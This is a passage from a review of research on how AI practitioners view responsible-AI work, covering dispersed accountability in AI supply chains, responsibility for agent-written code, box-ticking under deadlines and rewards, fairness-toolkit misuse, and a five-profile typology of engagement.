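A short written argument barely changed these views in Field's study, but longer conversations look more promising. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, most chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Five to six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed, whereas Field compared ratings before and after the reading.

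Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies, and one said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Sceptics replied that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. They do, but that doesn't easily explain why 1,171 employees of such companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which could slow their own industry. The signatories may still be wrong about the danger.

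### Evidence that should change a practitioner's mind

A practitioner who thinks the harms are exaggerated should ask for their own system's error rates for each group it affects, and find out what happens to people when it is wrong. Suppose the hospital model predicts stays that are two days too short for low-income patients and half a day too short for everyone else, and patients lose beds as a result. Those results would show harm whether or not news reports exaggerate. If a test on enough patients finds no meaningful gap, the practitioner was right about that risk in that system.

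New principles or a bigger launch event should not persuade anyone who suspects that responsible AI is just publicity. Decisions in which the employer gives something up, such as delaying a release or abandoning a feature, are better evidence. An employee could ask the governance team how many of its last 50 assessments changed a product, what the changes were, and whether a reviewer can stop a release. If no assessment changed a product and no reviewer can stop a release, the suspicion is probably justified, unless all 50 systems were harmless.

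The best evidence on the claim that RAI offers nothing usable would come from a trial in which comparable teams examine the same system, some with a particular tool and some without it, and researchers count the real problems each team finds. A company can run a simpler version in an afternoon, using an old system whose faults it already knows. It gives the documentation to two similar groups of engineers who never worked on the system, gives only one group the tool, and compares how many of the known faults each group finds. If the tool makes no difference, the company has a good reason to try another one.

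## The view that responsibility lies with someone else

A practitioner may accept that AI systems cause harm, and that their own might, but think someone else should prevent it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged harms, but usually thought another team or company should deal with them.

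### How modularity divides knowledge

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from components made by different people. Programmers have built large systems this way since the 1970s because someone who uses a component only has to know what goes into it and what comes out, so a team can repair one part without understanding the rest. But developers can usually connect two components without knowing who is missing from the training data or what happens to a person who gets a wrong answer.

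An impact assessment requires that kind of information, and practitioners gave several reasons for thinking they couldn't or needn't supply it. Some felt they had no power over the outcome, like the open-source contributor who said of harmful uses, "you can't control that." Others lacked the facts, like the student building cancer-detection software who couldn't judge the limits of his images because he didn't know how the X-ray machine worked. Still others didn't see it as their job, and one participant said responsible AI was not something "someone would tell me from the top to worry about." At another company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments while a researcher who talked to customers did not, though he suspected his answers would be more useful.

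### A translation that loses one word

Suppose a clinic uses an app to translate discharge instructions into Somali. The sentence "Do not take this medicine with aspirin" loses its "not," and a patient takes both. Four parties contributed to that translation, and each knew something relevant:

| Party | What it knew | What it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset collector | The Somali text came from government websites and contained little about medicine | Who would train a model on it |
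| Model developer | The model made more mistakes in Somali than in most languages | That anyone would use it for medical instructions |
| App company | Its customers were clinics | How well the model handled Somali |
| Clinic | Patients took the instructions home, where nobody could check them | That nobody had tested the app on medical Somali |

None of them knew enough to predict the mistake. An engineer with all four facts would probably have seen the danger within minutes.

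The people Widder and Nafus interviewed worked on unrelated products, but their remarks show what practitioners in such positions say about one another. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models called its applications "potentially endless" and could think of no misuse specific to it. An engineer who built translation demos said the data came from official sources and that his team did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework because others had written it. He built the demos to show off performance, so he didn't expect anyone to check the output for bias. He assumed any engineer who used them later would know about bias, and placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service.

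A technical lead at a virtual-reality company, whose clients were in the defense industry, worked much closer to the customer. He distrusted Facebook, which supplied the headsets and the platform his product depended on, and said his company was "putting our foundation on sand." His company vetted its customers, and the uses of its product were plain, but the engineers left questions about those uses to the program managers who dealt with customers. He was glad to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects."

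Customers often cannot take over this responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they know best how they will use a system, but may not know the weaknesses its developers have found. The translation engineer left bias for the client to handle, though the client probably knew the least about the model.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and Klyman (2025) criticize AI supply chains for having too little modularity. Their claim is compatible with Widder and Nafus's, though it seems to be the opposite. Companies divide the work as if the components were independent, but mistakes don't stay inside one component. If the app printed the wrong date, an engineer could find the faulty part and replace it. But the missing "not" could come from the data, the training or the way the app splits sentences, and no single company can inspect all three.

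Modularity is a plausible cause of the attitude, but the interviews can't show how much it contributes, because Widder and Nafus did not compare their participants with engineers who build and run a whole system in one company. Some participants also gave commercial reasons, such as a fear that ethical discussions would drive customers away.

### Where practitioners place responsibility

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, a third each from companies, the public sector and universities. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they assigned much of the responsibility to lawmakers, employers and clients, who set the terms of a project, and to users and the machines themselves once the project was finished.

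One participant said an organization first asks whether something is legal, while ethics is "nice to think about." Another relied on the standards of a "highly, highly ethical" company but couldn't recall what its motto stood for. A third said the final decision was "up to the client." But a fourth said accountability never came up because clients didn't understand the algorithms well enough to raise it.

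The participants still accepted some responsibility. Orr and Davis call them "constrained autonomous agents," meaning that other people set their goals but they decide how to reach them. Those decisions can matter a great deal. One participant described data scientists who are told only to maximize clicks and profit, and who end up placing the company's advertisements on a neo-Nazi site because its visitors click so often, although nobody meant to support the site.

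*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reports on interviews with 40 developers around the world in 2022. Of the 37 who were asked, 27 said they had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was at some point in the previous five years. Most of the 40 would turn to colleagues or managers for help, but nine said they had nowhere to go. Only one would ask the community affected by the system. A roboticist said that during development "nobody is going to ask you how ethical issues were considered," although people would come back to the developer if there were complaints.

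The same interviews suggest that many developers have some control. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a component while someone investigated a possible harm. Another 13 said they could take the matter to a manager, and only seven said they lacked the authority. Many also made ethical choices that they described as technical, such as how much safety to give up for more fairness. The interviewees were willing to discuss ethics, and more than half had doctorates, so junior staff may have less authority. Whether developers feel safe using their authority to stop a project also depends heavily on the employer.

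### The agent as a tool

These interviews all took place before companies widely used AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, asked 11 people who develop, market or sell agents about three invented cases. In one, an agent assigned jobs to field workers, and some customers used its output to decide on bonuses and dismissals. The agent turned out to favor men, younger workers and people without children.

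Roberts and Zarrin found three ways of reasoning about such cases:

- **Customer-centered:** The provider should obey the law and supply a reliable product, and customers decide how to use it. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- **Design-centered:** The provider should build in safeguards, such as a check on the agent's strategy or a person who makes the final decision.
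- **Ethics-centered:** The provider has moral duties beyond the law and the customer's wishes. A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

Most participants relied mainly on one of these, but sorting the answers took a lot of judgment. Roberts and Zarrin quote an engineering manager as an example of design-centered reasoning, then describe the same person as consistently customer-focused. It is therefore safer to use the three categories to classify arguments rather than people.

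The engineer was right that OneNote, a note-taking program, can't be to blame for a robbery, because it only stores a plan that the robber wrote. The scheduling agent, however, developed a preference for men that no customer had requested. The customers are responsible for dismissing people based on its output, while the provider is responsible for how carefully it looked for such patterns before selling the agent. The interview script also included an instruction for participants to assume that whoever set up the system fully understood how it would work. This assumption makes it easier to hold the customer responsible than in most real cases.

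### No knowledge and no control

Most of these answers rest on the same argument. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and done something to prevent it. An engineer who supplies one component can do neither, so the engineer is not responsible.

It is reasonable not to blame suppliers for misuse they could neither foresee nor control. But knowledge and control are matters of degree, and practitioners often have some of each. One team that Widder and Nafus studied supplied software that detects whether a picture contains a face. The team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to build a system that identifies people by their faces. A determined customer could still train such a system, but it would take more work. Another company canceled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software.

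Another problem with the argument is that all four parties to the Somali translation could use it, leaving nobody responsible for what happened to the patient. Political theorists and philosophers of technology call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them to account. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) examines the excuses this problem can give developers and concludes that developers' marginal role as moral agents is unjustifiable.

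Suppose each of four parties would catch a mistake half the time if it checked, independently of the others. If all four check, the mistake gets through about 6 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). If each leaves the check to the other three, it gets through every time. Each party is responsible for the check it skipped, even though none controls the whole chain.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a similar chain of four companies and a user, and notes that it is difficult to prove what share of the harm each one caused. It suggests borrowing from American toxic-waste law, which makes each contributor liable for its share and puts the burden of proof on any that deny it. A court may struggle to divide liability among four companies, but that doesn't mean none of them is liable.

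Practitioners can also foresee some misuse without knowing who will commit it. One of Orr and Davis's participants compared AI suppliers to someone who builds guns for the army: "you just did your job and you made the tool." That is a poor defense, because shooting people is a foreseeable use of an army's guns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the opposite view in a 1947 letter, which Ruster quotes. He couldn't control how others used his work, but he could decide what to publish, and he did not expect to publish any more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists."

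Often, though, the practitioner doesn't know about the danger, and then it matters how hard it would have been to find out. The app company could have asked its supplier about Somali, or paid a translator to check 200 medical sentences. If it did neither, its ignorance is a poor excuse. One of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed looked through a client's videos for a project called "object tracking" and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realized that the system would record their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. A colleague who had never watched the videos could have truthfully said that he knew of no problem.

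This duty has limits. Someone who gives away a software library can't contact 10,000 users. Some practitioners would like to know more than they are told. One participant who wondered where his software ended up said, "that's one thing I would really like to be informed." What people should find out depends on how hard it is to learn and how bad the harm could be. The library's author can at least say which languages the tests covered, warn against medical use and give users a way to report mistakes.

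Widder and Nafus propose three ways to bring the scattered knowledge together. Companies could keep the present division of work but pass along a model card, with each company adding what it knows. They could also build closer ties, for instance by writing such disclosures into contracts and having customers question their suppliers. The most radical proposal is to give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus cite a North Carolina project that created a patient intake form with community health workers, meeting weekly for 19 months and less often for six more. Few companies would accept that pace. Questioning suppliers looks like the best place to start, because the clinic or the app company could do it immediately, but the interviews don't show whether any of the three approaches would prevent harm.

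### The case against blaming engineers

A serious objection to all this is that the engineer who connected the app to the model probably didn't choose the customers, the budget or the release date. If an executive canceled the Somali test to save money, firing the engineer would punish the wrong person and leave the executive free to cancel the next test. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the failure takes the blame despite having little control over it.

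The objection is right about who should pay and who has the most power to change things, and European law also puts the burden on companies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. A supplier can't escape liability just because another company sold the finished product.

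In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin agrees that legal responsibility should lie with the companies that deploy AI or with their chief executives, but thinks developers should still account for their own choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. The scandal brought down a government, but the public discussion left out the developers, who might have explained who chose those criteria and whether anyone objected.

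Griffin also argues that companies benefit from treating developers as "code monkeys" who do as they are told, because ethical questions can reduce profits. If so, an engineer who says that ethics is management's job is doing what management wants. Holding executives responsible is compatible with expecting engineers to report what they know, and even depends on it, because executives can otherwise say that nobody told them.

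### When an agent writes the code

Coding agents can create a similar division of knowledge even when a developer works alone. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that introduces a division-by-zero bug into a university's enrollment system. A developer approves the change without paying close attention, the program fails, and a student can't enroll. The model wrote the faulty line, but that doesn't settle who should have caught it or who must get the student enrolled.

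So far, people do not seem to be handing responsibility to AI. Camargo reports that among the 30 participants in *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), the more the AI contributed, the less people felt the code was theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for working systems stayed fairly stable. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) likewise saw responsibility as a human duty and thought the code belonged to whoever had the idea and guided the work. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examined the views of four prominent programmers, all of whom kept responsibility for the results. One of them, Mitchell Hashimoto, insists on a thorough manual review before anyone ships code written by AI.

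These answers also make a developer look good, and accepting accountability is easy before anything has gone wrong. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined the behavior as well as the feelings of 33 students who used coding agents. Seventeen felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of them couldn't have modified it without the agent. The median student read only 30 percent of the generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's record). One student blamed the deadline and the "100 thousand lines" for the lack of review. Professionals may be more careful, but these students show that people can sincerely accept responsibility for code they don't understand.

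Some evidence suggests that people keep working on what agents produce. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which humans made 83.2 percent of the commits. That figure may overstate human involvement, since developers can commit an agent's work under their own names.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found throughout that the companies selling them leave responsibility with the user. OpenAI requires users to evaluate the output for accuracy, and GitHub makes them fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Anthropic's terms limit its liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Developers rarely see these obligations while they work.

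Treude considers the arrangement coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent makes many changes by itself. Assigning liability in a contract doesn't give a developer time to read 100,000 lines. Developers can still accept only what they can check, by asking for smaller changes or testing the finished service. In Camargo's example, the developer could have enrolled an imaginary student and looked for the new entry in the academic record, which would probably have exposed the fault before a real student ran into it.

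## Box-ticking, and how far deadlines and rewards explain it

Box-ticking means completing a required responsible-AI (RAI) step with the least effort and without reflection. People can do this without thinking that RAI is irrelevant, hyped or someone else's job. They may fill in every field of an impact assessment on time and learn nothing about their system. Box-ticking is harder to notice than open refusal because a manager who counts completed forms will think the program is succeeding.

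A team can spend two days on an assessment and still be box-ticking, if all it does is copy paragraphs from an old one. The team with the birthday-candle model could write a good assessment in under an hour because it already had the error rates.

### How a required step becomes a formality

Box-ticking is likely when a company requires a step and checks whether people have completed it but not how well, because a careless form then gets the same approval as a careful one. Judging quality can take days, since a reviewer has to understand the system and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

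In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues relate this to "decoupling," a concept from the sociology of organizations. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt formal structures to appear legitimate, while daily work often continues much as before. For instance, a school principal may introduce a policy to improve teaching but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added in 2012 that people can also follow a policy faithfully without getting much closer to its goal. They expected this to happen more often where results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness.

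Companies can tick boxes too. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Firms there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. An engineer given such a requirement without the means to meet it can do little except tick the box.

Even a minimal answer on an assessment or checklist can be useful if it is honest. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where an assessment early in development could flag a product as a "sensitive use" and send it to a committee. Interviewees elsewhere doubted that a checklist would change a product by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the team. A truthful "yes" is enough to prompt this kind of review, but the process fails when a team has learned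 which answer avoids it.

### Running every fairness metric

The best evidence of box-ticking in technical work comes from a study of fairness toolkits, which are software libraries for measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 practitioners a dataset and asked them to explore whether machine learning could predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days. Twenty had already used one of two popular toolkits, Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, did the hospital task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then did a similar task, predicting how much medical care people would use.

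The toolkits helped the newcomers think about fairness. In the hospital task they did not naturally do so, but after the tutorial they discussed whether the model's output might be unfair and how to balance fairness against accuracy. One of them, P17, imagined running a quick check and thinking, "Oh, there is something there I didn't think of."

However, 12 of the 30 participants trusted the toolkit uncritically. They ran every available metric without considering what it meant or whether it suited the task, then declared the model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. P13, who already believed in the techniques, said "I have faith in it" of a toolkit that implemented them correctly.

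A small invented example shows why running every metric doesn't settle whether a model is fair. Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide which patients get a phone call from a nurse after they go home, and tests it on 200 past patients:

| | City patients | Rural patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 100 | 100 |
| Returned within 30 days | 40 | 20 |
| Selected by the model for a call | 40 | 20 |
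| Selected, and did return | 32 | 16 |

One common metric, statistical parity, compares the share of each group that the model selects. The model selects 40 percent of city patients and 20 percent of rural patients, so it does badly on this metric. Another metric, equal opportunity, looks only at patients who did return and compares the share of them in each group that the model had selected. The model had selected 32 of the 40 city patients who returned and 16 of the 20 rural patients, which is 80 percent for both groups, so it does perfectly on this metric.

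To decide which result matters, somebody has to find out why fewer rural patients came back. If they were healthier, it makes sense to call fewer of them. But if they live three hours away and stayed home when they got worse, their relapses aren't in the records, and the reassuring 80 percent covers only the patients who managed to return. Running a dozen metrics and reporting the good ones is box-ticking, even if it takes a lot of computation.

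The participants in this study had no launch date or bonus at stake. They were unpaid volunteers who typically wanted to learn about the subject or help research, yet two fifths of them applied the metrics mechanically. Some box-ticking therefore seems to come from not knowing what a step is for. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from the code did not think about what the metrics meant. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, and an interview of an hour or two leaves little time for thought. The interviewers also influenced the results, since P20 said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

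*Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) found no common standard in developers' concerns and practices, so reviewers have little to compare a developer's answer against.

### Documents written for the file

"Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox," one participant (P3) told Balayn and colleagues. Research on documentation partly supports this. According to Deng and colleagues, teams often kept no responsible-AI documentation before 2023, largely because their employers didn't recognize its importance or reward it. Documentation has since become more standard, often with a designated person in charge, but several studies still found that teams treated it as a compliance task. Practitioners also worried that their own responsible-AI processes were becoming "check-the-box" exercises because they lacked time and staff. In studies from 2024 and 2025, tight schedules often limited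 practitioners to surface-level checks for bias.

Documents also go out of date. A model card written in March is of limited use in May if the team has retrained the model six times since. An engineer who expects this has little reason to write a good card unless somebody will have time to update it.

Some employers have started to reward the work. In their review, Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which good documentation had become part of some practitioners' key performance indicators, the targets a company uses to evaluate them. They credit this with keeping people engaged in a laborious task, which is consistent with incentives being a cause of box-ticking. But people also write more documents when they are evaluated on them, so a company should check whether anyone has used the documents to find or fix a fault.

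### What employers reward

Many researchers blame employers. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give RAI lower priority than other AI development. Managers assign engineers to build models and leave few for fairness testing. RAI staff often have to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams, and leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a release.

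This count shows how common the complaint is, but not how much box-ticking it explains. In the same review, practitioners lacked expertise or training in more than 120 studies, and RAI tools and guidance were too abstract in more than 100. Most studies evidently mention several problems. Many of the people interviewed were also champions, who know their employers' failings well but may find it easier to blame management than to admit that they failed to persuade their colleagues.

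Performance reviews are a more specific cause. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on RAI at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did so outside their official job. Interviewees most commonly said their employers judged them on work that generated revenue, and some volunteers couldn't work out how to present their RAI work in a performance review. Those on product teams often had to express it in clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, and preventing discrimination may not improve any of these numbers.

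Most interviewees' organizations acted only under outside pressure. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organization. Some also said employers rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer who shows that a simple rule would work, or that the company shouldn't build the system, has less to present at the end of the year. When Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings at a workshop, several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to veto an AI system.

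Launch dates add to the problem. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them in responsible-AI roles at technology companies, who described product teams as largely agreeable. One interviewee, Sam, said nobody was antagonistic but that teams might reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for advice only after they trained the model, when changes were most expensive. People who advised teams at the design stage had better experiences.

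Company targets also influence what people count as evidence. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. Another interviewee recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, who asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The question is reasonable for people who work toward numerical targets, but it can lead to box-ticking, because a team that has reached 80 percent may stop asking who is in the remaining 20 percent.

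Frequent reorganizations make persuasion harder. James had three bosses in three months. A champion may spend half a year winning over a product team, only for the company to split it up.

Incentives may not explain everything in these interviews. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an RAI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers who don't know the team exists can't have rejected its advice to meet a deadline.

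A director named Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed every launch. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem around a launch. Yet academics had repeatedly criticized the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. His trust in the launch process may be sincere, and a larger responsible-AI budget wouldn't necessarily change it.

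More recent research has produced similar findings. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that companies don't apply ethical guidelines well enough in everyday engineering, and that a strong ethical culture is critical. About half the survey respondents worked in software development rather than AI, so the study adds only modest support.

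### Start-ups

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support RAI work, as we would expect if a shortage of time and money causes box-ticking. In a 2021 study they cite, by Crockett and colleagues, practitioners in start-ups and small businesses recognized that they should test their models for bias and make them explainable, but the pressure to survive left them little room to do so. This also helps explain why the start-up developers mentioned earlier set aside their ethical concerns on the grounds that they were only building a prototype.

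A two-week assessment takes about an eighth of the time left to a start-up with four months of cash, whereas a large company can usually survive the delay. But start-ups also tend to have no RAI specialists, so comparing them with large companies can't separate the effects of lacking time from those of lacking knowledge. Start-ups may have one advantage, since a founder who learns of a problem can sometimes change the product the same afternoon.

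### The risk of raising a concern

Answering honestly takes time, and it can also be risky for an engineer. Sam told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more brakes on a product was "a risky thing to do." Another interviewee, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. He left because he would have had to be the whistleblower if a problem came up close to a launch, and nothing protected him. Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that the people most invested in the work often belonged to marginalized groups. People from these groups therefore bear much of the risk.

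Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, and four participants refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed some of the worst cases, though people with no complaints may also have been less interested in taking part.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked a broader group of software engineers about their ethical concerns, collecting 115 survey responses and conducting 21 interviews across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether the engineers' industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve a concern. Widder and colleagues conclude that people need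 power, including collective power, to fix ethical problems, as well as help identifying them.

The main task in an impact assessment is to identify problems. Someone who expects nobody to act on them may see little point in answering fully, especially if the answer creates a written record that they knew about a danger and shipped the product anyway. But many of the developers Griffin and colleagues interviewed said they had the power to pause a project.

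Many developers care about the effects of their work, at least afterward. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 software developers surveyed by researchers in Oslo had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This makes it hard to blame careless work on indifference alone, although regret after a release doesn't show what stopped people from acting before it.

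### Forty questions before a launch

A hypothetical case shows how an engineer who cares about harm can sensibly choose to do the minimum on responsible-AI work. Her product launches in ten working days, and she has 64 hours to work on it. Each of the two remaining features takes 30 hours and earns her a $4,000 bonus if she finishes it on time. The company also requires an impact assessment with 40 questions.

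She can answer each question in three minutes from what she already knows, or spend an average of 45 minutes on each, asking customer support about complaints and testing the model on different groups. The reviewer checks only that she has answered every question.

| | Quick answers | Careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the form | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Time left for features | 62 hours | 34 hours |
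| Features finished | 2 | 1 |
| Bonus | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Outcome of the review | Approved | Approved |

The bonus gives her a reason to answer quickly, but suppose she ignores it and wants only to prevent harm. She estimates a 20 percent chance that careful answers would reveal a serious problem she would otherwise miss. She sees only a 10 percent chance that anyone would act on the discovery in time, because the reviewer can't move the launch date. By her estimates, the 28 extra hours have a 2 percent chance of preventing harm (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02).

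If she answers quickly and finishes both features, she has two hours left to test the one failure that already worries her, in code she can fix without permission. If the test has even a 5 percent chance of preventing a serious problem, it does more good than filling out the form carefully and takes a fourteenth of the time.

Now suppose she gets the form while she is still designing the product, and the reviewer can delay the launch. If the chance of action rises to 80 percent, careful answers have a 16 percent chance of preventing harm. That makes them worth the effort for her purpose, but she still loses $4,000. Unless the company also gave her credit for the assessment, it would be relying on her to pay for it.

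Her reasoning has two problems. She has to estimate the chance of finding an unknown problem before she looks for one, and people who overlook a harm will probably guess too low. Her quick answers can also mislead others. If she writes "no known risks," a colleague may assume she looked for some. "Not tested" would be true and takes no longer to write. She could answer the two most important questions carefully and the other 38 quickly, which would take about three and a half hours and still let her finish both features.

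### Disengagement despite support

A lack of resources does not fully explain resistance to responsible-AI work. At the organization Nahar and colleagues observed, data scientists did only minimal responsible-AI tasks despite coaching, and only when their managers asked directly.

This is weaker evidence against incentives as a whole explanation. Client deadlines still took priority in that organization, and coaching reduces the effort a form requires without increasing the reward. In the hypothetical case, a good coach might cut each careful answer from 45 minutes to 30, but the form would still take 20 hours, and the engineer would still miss one feature and lose half her bonus.

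Better evidence comes from people who behave differently under similar incentives. The 11 volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues did RAI work that their jobs didn't require, and some put their own careers at risk. Ali and colleagues' interviewees encountered skepticism on product teams but also "deeply curious and empathetic people." Personal values and interests clearly matter, but companies can't expect most employees to work without credit, and advocates who do the work alone may burn out.

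A person's attitude is also hard to separate from the organization's influence, because people learn from what happens to their work. An engineer who wrote three careful assessments and never got a reply has good reason to call the fourth one paperwork. She may sound dismissive to an interviewer even though she is describing her employer accurately. A participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues said in a job interview that a music service should recommend songs worth listening to. The manager called these "idealistic thoughts" and said the company was all about revenue. A new employee who hears this may soon stop raising such ideas.

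Employers may also be able to improve attitudes. In *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses in 2021 and 2022. They distinguish the values a company announces from those it follows in its decisions, and participants said the values their companies followed encouraged moral conduct. But the researchers recruited the companies through meetings with senior directors or human resources staff, which probably favored firms comfortable with the subject. The employees were also describing their own employers, and the study did not test whether their products caused less harm.

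### How to separate the two explanations

If deadlines and rewards cause box-ticking, changing them should improve people's work, even if nobody tries to change their minds. If attitude is the cause, people who consider RAI pointless can be expected to keep doing the minimum and use any extra time for something else.

A delayed launch is a simple way to test whether lack of time explains box-ticking. Suppose a supplier is late and a product team unexpectedly gets another month. If none of the engineers go back to the questions they rushed, lack of time wasn't the only obstacle. This still wouldn't show that they don't care, because a team whose bonus depends on features will probably spend the month on features.

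A company could get a clearer answer by randomly dividing its product teams into two groups. Both would receive the same form and coaching. Teams in one group would also get protected hours for the assessment, as much credit for it in performance reviews as for a feature, and a reviewer who can delay a launch. Beforehand, everyone would rate the usefulness of several engineering practices, including RAI assessments, so that researchers could record attitudes toward the assessments without singling them out.

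The researchers would then have to measure the quality of the work. They could hide known faults in a test version of each system and count how many the teams find and fix. The results could support several conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Teams with time, credit and a reviewer find many more faults, including teams that had rated RAI as useless | Incentives were the main obstacle |
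| Among those teams, only the ones that already valued RAI improve | People need both the incentive and the motivation |
| Those teams do no better than the others | Attitude or lack of knowledge was the main obstacle |

The last result would need a follow-up, because the volunteers who ran every fairness metric were willing to do the work but often didn't understand it. A short exercise, such as explaining the conflicting results for city and rural patients, would show whether a team has the necessary knowledge. If the team can explain the conflict but still doesn't look for the faults in its own system, attitude is the more likely cause.

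After six months, the company could withdraw the extra credit from some teams but leave the protected hours and the reviewer in place. If those teams then find fewer faults, they were probably working for the credit. If they find as many as before, they may have come to value the work or formed a habit. The researchers would have to plant different faults each time, because teams that earn credit for finding faults will soon share a list of the usual ones.

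## Five profiles of engagement and how people are sorted into them

Two engineers can hand in the same careless impact assessment for different reasons. One thinks responsible AI (RAI) is nonsense, while the other never learned what the questions mean. Their manager needs to know which is which, because an explanation may help the second engineer and only annoy the first. Nahar and colleagues tried to make such distinctions by sorting the 29 participants in their experiment into five profiles:

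| Profile | Participants | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor | 2 | Openly dismisses RAI as irrelevant or hype |
| Indifferent | 6 | Calls RAI important but has done little about it |
| Follower | 7 | Does RAI work because the employer enforces it |
| Learner | 9 | Knows little about RAI but is willing to learn |
| Champion | 5 | Pursues RAI work without needing a requirement or reward |

P17, one of the two Resistors, dismissed RAI as irrelevant to code generation and said, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." P17 spent two minutes on the first fairness goal and wrote down no harms. P5, an Indifferent, spent seven minutes on the same goal and listed vague harms, such as unreliable performance, with equally general remedies. P25, a Follower, left the section blank and later asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?"

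The Learners included five people who admitted they knew little and four who didn't realize how much they were missing. P15, one of those four, was surprised by a harm in the researchers' examples and said, "But being a data scientist, that's not good." P29, a Champion, only skimmed the examples before listing harms independently.

### How the sorting worked

Participants completed a survey and answered questions about their past work, which let the researchers compare what participants said they valued with what they had done. For example, a data scientist might rate fairness testing as very useful. If she can describe how she compared error rates for her last model, her past work supports that rating, but if she has never run such a test, she looks like an Indifferent.

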